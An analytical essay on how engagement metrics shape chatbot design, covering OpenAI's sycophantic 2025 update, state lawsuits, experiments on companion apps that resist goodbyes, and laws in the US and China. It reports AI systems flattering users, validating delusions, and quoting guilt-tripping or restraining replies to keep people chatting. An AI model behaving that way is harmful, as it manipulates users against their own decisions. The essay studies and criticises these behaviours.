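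Choosing versions this way can favour features that keep people coming back, even if nobody trains for them. An update meant to improve coding will also change how the model greets people, how readily it agrees and how it ends an answer. If the company keeps the updates that raise the return rate and drops the rest, whatever brings people back will accumulate. That will include better answers, but it may also include flattery, unnecessary follow-up questions and a reluctance to admit ignorance, since admitting it might send the user to a rival. The process can also work against fixes, because an update that only removed flattery might well lose its A/B test.

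The main objection is that this kind of selection is weak. The best of five versions is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and picking it supplies at most 2.3 bits of information. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so choosing among five versions each time would supply fewer than 12 bits in total. Reinforcement learning uses scores for an enormous number of answers, so training probably did more than selection to make HH sycophantic. But the launch decision was the last chance to stop HH from being released, and the metrics used in that decision favoured it.

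Selection for the daily return rate may also have acted over several updates rather than one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates in early 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT and made it behave more like a friend and confidant. Repeated selection would produce that pattern, but changes in training alone could also have produced it.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot was the cause, but they matter for the metric because some of these people were using ChatGPT for hours every day. Suppose an A/B test gives a new version to 100,000 people, and 100 of them go from using it every other day to using it every day because they have become deluded.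 The daily return rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, which is too small a change to notice and would look like an improvement if someone did.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The first promise matters more, because a sycophancy test can only detect a fault that somebody has already thought of.

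### OpenAI's case for counting returns

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

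This is a better position than just wanting more usage. Someone with a fixed-price subscription pays the same for a five-minute chat as for a three-hour one, and the longer chat costs OpenAI more in computing. The company does well if that person continues to find the subscription worth paying for. They can switch to Claude or Gemini at any time, and have probably tried one of them. OpenAI also made changes that a company trying to maximize time spent would avoid. In August 2025, it added reminders to take a break during long sessions and released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Some users complained that the new model was cold.

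(The break reminder offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Anyone who wants to stop by pressing a button has to pay ChatGPT a compliment first.)

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had brought usage metrics to a company of researchers. He told the Times that when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. In March 2026 a host of BG2Pod asked him to divide 100 points among the metrics on his dashboard, and he put all of them on long-term retention. If enough people come back in three months, he said, "you're really solving their problems". He thinks revenue follows from that, and gave the example of a more efficient GPT-4 model that increased both retention and revenue after OpenAI made it free.

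He had just said that there is no single thing to optimise, and that the true measure of success is whether ChatGPT helps people reach their goals. So he seems to regard three-month retention as the best available proxy for helping people, which is easier to defend than treating the two as the same.

The interview also contains some evidence for his view. The host, citing third-party data, described ChatGPT's retention curves as "smiling". The share of a group of new users who remain active normally falls and then levels off, but with ChatGPT it falls and later rises, because people who had stopped using it come back. Turley says this happens because people take months to discover what they can delegate. Habit doesn't easily explain why people would return after they had stopped using it.

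### What a return after three months can show

A three-month interval filters out the effects of novelty and of any one pleasant conversation, because both have worn off by then. If gratification fades within hours, hardly anyone would come back after three months because of an impulse from the first day.

Dependence, however, lasts and can grow. Smokers keep buying cigarettes after three months too, and many who quit start again, so even a smiling curve is compatible with dependence. The following invented figures compare a plain version of a chatbot with a flattering one that helps slightly fewer people and makes more people dependent.

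| Of 1,000 new users | Share who return after three months | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it useful | 60% | 500 | 480 |
| Become dependent on it | 90% | 20 | 60 |
| Neither | 5% | 480 | 460 |
| Total returning after three months | | 342 | 365 |

The flattering version has higher three-month retention, 36.5% against 34.2%, although it triples the number of dependent users. These users count for more in the total because they almost never leave. The result would be different if flattery drove away many of the people who wanted useful answers, as OpenAI's argument assumes it will in the long run. That may be right for someone checking a contract, who will eventually find out that the advice was bad, but it is less likely for someone who wants to hear that their novel is a masterpiece or that their family is against them.

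Three-month returns can also reflect the difficulty of switching to a rival. Turley credits personalisation with increasing returns, since ChatGPT gets to know its users over time. This makes the answers more relevant, but it also means that someone who switches has to start again with a chatbot that knows nothing about them. He also says that ChatGPT used to be a "worky" product whose use fell at weekends and in the summer, and that people now use it for many personal purposes. The old weekend dip was somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that people came when they had a job to do. Weekend use is now harder to interpret, because a returning user could be planning meals or avoiding their friends.

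The measure also misses some successes. A person who used ChatGPT to get through a divorce or an immigration application and no longer needs it counts as a lost user.

Three-month results also arrive too late to help the company choose between versions. With five major updates in a year, or about one every ten weeks, the result for one update would arrive after the next had replaced it. The company needs a faster measure, and in April 2025 the measures it used included daily returns. Daily returns then serve as a proxy for three-month returns, which are themselves a proxy for usefulness. Turley's preference for long-term results would have done little to stop HH unless OpenAI was willing to delay the launch.

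Three-month retention is still a better measure than minutes or next-day returns. It would be reasonable evidence of usefulness if OpenAI also surveyed returning users and found that few wanted to use ChatGPT less. OpenAI says it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but the August post doesn't explain how.

### A goal of 5% more daily users

In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

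The goal is modest. If weekly users open ChatGPT on two days a week on average, OpenAI could reach the goal by getting each of them to open it on one more day every ten weeks. It could also do so by attracting new people or fixing faults that put people off. But daily active users are a cruder measure than three-month retention, because the count goes up when someone who was content to use ChatGPT twice a week starts using it every day.

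The reason for the goal is more worrying than its size. OpenAI had made its chatbot less validating to protect vulnerable users, and a few months later it treated the result as a problem to fix. In the same month Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and users could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". Letting adults choose a warmer tone is defensible, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. But a team told to increase daily use has a reason, when it is unsure, to choose whatever brings people back.

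OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She repeated that when users come back to ChatGPT, it shows that the product is useful. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

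### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users hooked on conversations whether or not its answers were true, and made it sycophantic to manipulate them into talking for longer. The state says that ChatGPT routinely prolongs conversations by suggesting where to take them next, and that it imitates human feeling to win people's trust. It alleges that OpenAI profits from this through more training data, more expensive subscriptions and a higher market value. Among the practices it calls unfair are features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", including by children.

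One of Florida's examples is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded over several weeks that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to work out the theory fully, and he immediately upgraded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. If the account is accurate, Brooks would have counted as a satisfied customer by both return visits and subscription revenue.

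The April 2025 update supports part of Florida's case, because OpenAI released a sycophantic model after good results with users, despite its own testers' doubts. It gives much less support to the charge that the sycophancy was deliberate, since OpenAI describes it as a side effect of changes that had each looked harmless on their own. Florida may not need to prove intent, however, since the definition of unfair practices quoted in its complaint includes conduct "substantially injurious to consumers". In the passages on engagement, the state relies mainly on press reports and published research, including an MIT trial that linked heavier use to loneliness. It also cites a Washington Post analysis that found ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", a ratio that is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

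Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. States had made a similar argument against Meta over social media. Including Florida's, similar claims are now before nine state courts.

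OpenAI's reported replies are mostly about safety features. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company told reporters that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that policy should apply to the whole industry. In response to Florida, OpenAI noted that it had retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. That is a fair point about the current product, since the complaint links many of its cases to GPT-4o, but it doesn't address how OpenAI now chooses between versions.

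OpenAI and the states both think that people who keep coming back to ChatGPT tend to pay for it eventually. OpenAI says they come back because it helps them, while the states say many come back because it manipulates them. Usage figures can't settle the disagreement, because either explanation would produce the same figures.

### From weekly users to revenue

In early December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning that money counts for more the sooner it comes in. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the memo. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, instead of pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and its revenue was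 reportedly almost 20% below target.

Brockman meant that weekly users are a proxy for revenue. Nine months earlier, Turley had treated whether users came back as a proxy for solving their problems, and expected revenue to follow. The memo puts revenue first, at least for deciding what to work on.

Revenue has some advantages as a measure of value. Paying for something takes more thought than opening a free app, and a business that buys ChatGPT for its staff may check whether their work improves. But revenue gives little weight to people who never pay. It can also bring back the incentive that OpenAI rejected in 2025, because advertising usually earns more the longer people stay, and OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast.

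The memo also tells staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Suppose a pushy version of a chatbot earns $10 a month from each user for six months before they leave, while a more helpful version earns $6 a month for two years. The helpful version earns $144 in total and the pushy one $60. Discounting would put the pushy version ahead only if each month's money counted for over 13% less than the previous month's, which is far more than any normal rate. But the pushy version earns $60 in the first six months and the helpful one $36, so a team planning only that far ahead would choose the pushy version.

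Brockman made exceptions for some long-term projects, such as drug development. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users.

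## Companion apps that resist a goodbye, and laws on engagement techniques

Usage figures rarely show whether someone who kept chatting had wanted to stop, but a goodbye makes that intention clear. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps reply to a goodbye and what users do next. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving.

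### How six apps replied

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this in 200 separate conversations for each app. The paper's abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but the researchers sent the farewells themselves, and only the apps' replies were real.

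Two people then classified the replies. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced none that used a tactic to keep the user from leaving. Of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps, 374 (37.4%) used at least one. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
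| Premature exit | "We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
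| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish differs from the other apps because it has a different purpose. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a character who grabs the user's arm may be behaving as its fans like. The researchers do not determine whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or something the models picked up by accident.

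Chai's low rate is surprising because the company trained a reward model in 2023 to favour replies that kept users writing. Its methods may have changed since then. The researchers also tested Chai through an API, which may select replies differently from the app. Still, the result is a reason not to infer how an app handles goodbyes from the metric its company optimises.

### What people did next

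To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants the required time was over and asked them to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the first five lines in the table, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

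In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
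| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. Appealing to fear of missing out worked best, and people who got that reply sent over 15 times as many messages as the neutral group. The ratio is so large partly because the neutral group sent hardly any. The tactic added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

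Even a gain this small could win an A/B test. Suppose users send an average of 20 messages per conversation and a quarter of conversations end with a goodbye. If the chatbot answers each goodbye with "one more thing" and gets 3.4 extra messages each time, average conversation length rises by about 4%. Chai had detected smaller changes in its A/B tests.

### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

Afterwards, people rated how Jessie's reply had made them feel. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on behaviour is due to a change in feeling. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short bursts of complaint. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase.

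A further experiment with 1,160 people gives clearer evidence on enjoyment because it directly compares randomly assigned groups. A "one more thing" hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat, and from 50 to 68 after a five-minute chat. Enjoyment hardly differed in either case; after the 15-minute chat, it was 57 with the hook and 58 without it. The length of the earlier chat made no significant difference to how long people stayed, so the tactic doesn't need an established relationship to work.

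Curiosity probably explains only part of the effect. In the analysis, it accounted for only six or seven seconds of extra time, less than a tenth of the 82 seconds in the earlier experiment. People also gave their ratings after the conversation had ended, so what happened after the goodbye could have affected how they remembered it. Habit or politeness may be a simpler explanation for some of the rest of the extra time, since most people would answer an unfinished message like "I want to say one more thing".

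The conversations support this. The researchers read 250 in which people wrote at least once more after one of the tactics, and 75.4% of those people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Others were less polite, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" If that person sent another message, Chai's continuation label would have counted the reply that prompted the question as a good one.

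### What a longer conversation proves

These results weaken the case for treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction, even at a goodbye, where the link should be easiest to check. People sent many more messages without expecting to enjoy the conversation more, and most of those who wrote again were still trying to leave. A developer who saw only the message count would conclude that Jessie had become more enjoyable to talk to.

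The results provide much less information about the 15 minutes before the goodbye. Enjoyment ratings of 57 suggest that people found Jessie fairly pleasant, and the experiments don't show that most companion use is unwanted. A developer could therefore report use before the first goodbye separately from use after it.

Annoyed users may eventually leave, so an app that selects replies for retention as well as conversation length might drop its crudest tactics, but it might still keep the most effective one. In the experiment on intentions, begging and arm-grabbing made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others, but "one more thing" kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit.

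In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting such manipulation. Participants in the experiment, though, rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, although they didn't seem to hold it against the app. Detection may still help, since a newer summary of the research, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they perceive manipulative intent.

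The effect could be stronger or weaker in ordinary use than in the experiments. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and people who had somewhere to be might have resisted more. They had also known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may find "I need you" much harder to dismiss. Nobody tracked whether the participants returned, and all of them were adults. De Freitas and colleagues list teenagers and long-term harm among the topics still to study.

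### Manipulation, make-believe and choice

When a companion app answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you", it implies that someone will suffer if the user leaves. The app has no good grounds for implying this, and it does so just as the user is acting on a decision. The main reason to call such replies manipulative is that they work through a false belief or ordinary courtesy, rather than through anything that would make staying worthwhile. De Freitas and colleagues argue that they fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, which are designs that undermine a consumer's autonomy, meaning the ability to run one's life by one's own judgement.

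The line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to condemn, because friends say it too and it may be true. It becomes manipulative if nothing worth hearing follows, or if the app uses it because it keeps people from leaving. A reward model can learn to favor the line for that reason without anyone at the company intending it.

Philosophers also disagree about the role of intention. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of chatbots designed to be seen as human. Marchegiani, one of the philosophers it discusses, argues that deception may require an intention to mislead, so the main problem is the false beliefs that humanlike design encourages and their effect on autonomy. Bakir and McStay use the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for designs that deliberately exploit people's tendency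 to see human qualities in machines. But they accept that an illusion can be harmless if users knowingly and willingly take part and the designer means no harm. Zargham and colleagues are stricter and warn against deceptive emotional bonds even for a good cause, such as encouraging donations to charity.

The make-believe defence of companion apps is strong. Adults pay for films that frighten them and novels that end every chapter on a cliffhanger. Someone who chooses a possessive vampire as a companion presumably wants possessive behaviour, and it isn't obvious why a regulator should overrule that choice. Some people also get from a chatbot what they struggle to find elsewhere. In their review, Ferrario and colleagues found authors who argue that humanlike chatbots can make people more open to care and widen access to it, and De Freitas's own earlier research found that companions reduced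 loneliness. The review covers benefits in less depth than risks, but only six of its 22 studies were empirical, so many of the risks also rest on argument.

However, a user who agrees to a story in which a character tries to stop them leaving has not agreed to be kept from leaving the app. A user who types "I have to sleep now" may be speaking in character, and the chatbot may be unable to tell. Letting them go is safer, because a role-player who wanted a scene can carry on, while a tired person who is made to feel guilty loses sleep.

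Knowing that the companion is a machine may not be enough protection either. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk with a chatbot called Day for a month. One man who had been teasing it with nonsense stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". Guilt had no measurable effect in the 15-minute chats with Jessie, which De Freitas and colleagues had thought likely because the acquaintance was so short. The study of Day suggests that guilt can develop over weeks, but its sample is too small to show how often.

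Day also had conversational strategies that its users didn't know about. It kept going deeper into a subject in one mode and kept changing the subject in the other. When one man tried to drop a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." At the end of the month, the researchers showed users these strategies, Day's psychological profile of them, and its goals for future conversations. One profile described a user's deep guilt about accepting kindness, and Day's goals included exploring where that guilt came from.

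All 22 saw their conversations differently after this, but their reactions varied. One woman decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another compared the strategies to the inside of a vacuum cleaner, which nobody needs to understand to vacuum. A third liked the design but would have preferred not to know about it, because he expected to spend future chats looking for hooks. Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

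Yun and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should let people inspect its strategy without forcing the explanation on everyone. They say users can often cope with a deceptive framing, but relying on deception to sustain engagement risks exploiting their willingness to play along. Their own study raised this concern, since people confided in Day for a month without knowing its goals. The researchers explained everything afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. A company with similar profiles would not have to explain anything, and it could use a note that someone feels guilty about kindness to choose the response to a goodbye that person would find hardest to resist.

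The argument from adult choice seems to support letting people have companions, including clingy ones. It gives much less support to an app that resists every user's exit by default, because few users chose that. A developer could offer the behaviour as a setting and count how many people switch it on.

### California removes its engagement clause

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, originally tried to restrict engagement itself. According to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, the bill required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The same clause covered rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method that keeps people playing slot machines. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), another analysis from that summer, described the target as "engagement-maximizing strategies that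 manipulate users emotionally".

The clause isn't in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. Amendments had also replaced independent audits with self-reporting and limited the regular reminders to users known to be minors. Some supporters dropped their support because of these changes, according to the Legislature's analysis.

The wording on engagement was so vague that a company could hardly have known what the clause allowed. A chatbot that asks a good question encourages a response, and almost any improvement to a product encourages usage. The part about unpredictable rewards was more precise, but it was also removed.

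The enacted law requires notices and safety procedures. Companies must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But an app could answer every goodbye from a teenager with "Please don't leave, I need you!" without breaching any of these duties. Someone who objected would have to rely on general consumer law, as the states suing OpenAI have done.

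New York's law, S-3008C, took effect in November 2025. It requires companion apps to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that the companion isn't human. These duties cover users of all ages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as the first with protections tailored to minors. Neither state restricts engagement techniques.

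Other states, including Connecticut, have taken up the subject, and Karpas reports that most of the hundreds of state bills introduced in the past two years rely on disclosure. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that disclosure misses the problem because nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot. The experiments also suggest this, since Jessie's hooks worked within minutes, long before a three-hour reminder would appear.

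### Washington bans techniques

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The law requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or aim their chatbot at minors. It defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" (Mayer Brown, 2026).

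The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the House sent to the Senate, listed eight such techniques. One was simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete their account. Others included excessive praise meant to prolong use, discouraging breaks, and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents. The Senate amended the bill, but the law still gives examples. The two surviving ones that LexBlog mentions are building romantic bonds and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

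The House's list covers some farewell tactics more clearly than others. "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly simulates abandonment, and the arm-grabbing character probably falls under discouraging breaks. Lines that arouse curiosity, such as "One more thing", kept people longest, but the list covers them least clearly. They fit neither description, and a court would have to decide whether they prolong an "emotional relationship".

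The definitions of some listed techniques also depend on purpose, such as praise "designed to" foster attachment. If a chatbot's flattery emerged from training with a reward model, the company could argue that nobody designed it. The clause on simulated distress avoids this problem because it describes only what the chatbot does and when.

Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told legislators that the list omitted the most powerful technique, having chatbots call themselves "I". Ferrario and colleagues conclude that simple humanlike features may be tolerable when they only make a chatbot easier to use, and that the serious problems arise when it simulates the role of a friend, partner or therapist. Their findings suggest a reason to leave the use of "I" off the list.

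Oregon has passed a similar law that takes effect on the same date. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's rules won't be enough in either state, partly because California has no comparable ban on manipulative techniques.

### China regulates dependence and design

ByteDance and others withdrew their companion apps because of China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which came into force on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued the rules. The rules' aims include protecting national security as well as individuals. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026)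 lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them.

The measures use engagement counts only to decide which companies need checking. Latham & Watkins explains that a company must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This is a sensible use of a crude number, because a popular app can do more harm than an obscure one, whether or not its users are satisfied.

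The public draft of December 2025 addressed goodbyes more directly than any of the American laws. It would have barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It would also have barred emotional companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave and required them to stop promptly when asked. Article 10 of the final measures also sets a design requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

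| Law | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | In force | Notices and safety procedures |
| New York, S-3008C | All users | In force | Notices and safety procedures |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Minors, for the rules on techniques | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Design techniques, notices and safety procedures |
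| China, Interim Measures | Users of humanlike AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Design and safety, with user counts as a trigger for assessments |

The European Union's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the farewell tactics resemble them. But the ban applies only to techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and an extra 82 seconds of chat is unlikely to meet that standard by itself.

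### Which kind of rule can work

None of these laws limits a company's engagement metrics, and California's abandoned clause shows why setting such a limit is difficult. A rule about outcomes would most directly address what lawmakers care about, but outcomes are hard to measure and to attribute to an app. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many times a year they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress, that the software detects distress better, or that the app has more users.

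Techniques are easier to check. A regulator could repeat the farewell study by opening test accounts, saying goodbye 200 times and reading the replies. Companies could respond by inventing tactics that aren't on the list, so a rule describing the situation would last longer than one describing the wording. Such a rule might require a chatbot to let users go when they say they are leaving, unless they have asked for something else.

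Such a rule could protect adults as well as minors while leaving people free to choose their companion. At present the strongest American restrictions cover only minors, although all the experimental evidence on farewells comes from adults. But the rule would apply to only some departures, since most users in the preliminary study left without saying goodbye. An app could also try to keep users a few messages earlier, before they said they were leaving.

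## Trials of chatbot use and wellbeing

The farewell experiments followed people for minutes, so they can't show whether weeks of talking to a chatbot leave people better or worse off. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on that question in 2025. Engagement in these studies mostly means how much people chose to use ChatGPT.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (roughly, use that a person struggles to control).

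Neither the voice nor the topic made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. But people who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to be more dependent on it.

The March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported small differences between the conditions. Those differences disappeared in the revision, which suggests that the evidence for them was weak. The trial could still have missed real effects. Each mode had about 330 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations between two modes, but not a much smaller one. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show what happens to people who don't.

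In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary use. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, which raises privacy questions, and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

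### Whether heavy use does the harm

Fang's team assigned the engaging voice to some participants but let everyone choose how long to talk. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore much weaker evidence of causation than the comparisons between conditions, though it was the more striking result.

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries that found signs of influence in both directions. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that use predicted later loneliness.

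Something else may also cause both heavy use and loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have a bad month, because of a breakup or a lost job, and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 700 score 40. If 40% of the people having a bad month become heavy users, and 10% of the others do, heavy users will average 52.6 and everyone else 44.4. Heavy users are about eight points lonelier even though the chatbot has no effect in this example. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't remove the gap if the breakup or job loss came afterwards.

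The same kind of correlation can also make a product look better than it is. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. After four weeks, people who had used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes reported better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, allowing for their starting scores. Ten extra active days were associated with 0.27 more points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The number of messages didn't predict any of these outcomes.

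Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and they had no comparison group. They included only people who answered the week-four questionnaire, so people who found Ash useless and left were unlikely to be counted. The median user spent about 84 minutes a day with Ash, which would be a cause for concern based on the OpenAI and MIT trial but a success based on the Ash study. Neither study can establish which interpretation is right, because neither assigned people an amount of time to spend with the chatbot.

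A longer study doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them to a second survey about a year later. People who used chatbots more for companionship had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 users answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about who they were.

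### Taking the assistant away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to an answer by randomising use itself. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly to get things done. A browser extension then blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

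Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for 14 days than in the other group. This effect is small, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but its mood and general wellbeing didn't improve significantly. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness persisted at 0.16 standard deviations.

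People who used assistants heavily each day gained about as much from stopping as lighter users did, although people who had held an account for longer gained more. If every extra hour of use did more harm, the heaviest users should have gained the most. The trial therefore supports a small effect of using assistants at all, but not the idea that loneliness rises steadily with minutes of use. The second conclusion is tentative because people estimated their own daily use and may have been far off.

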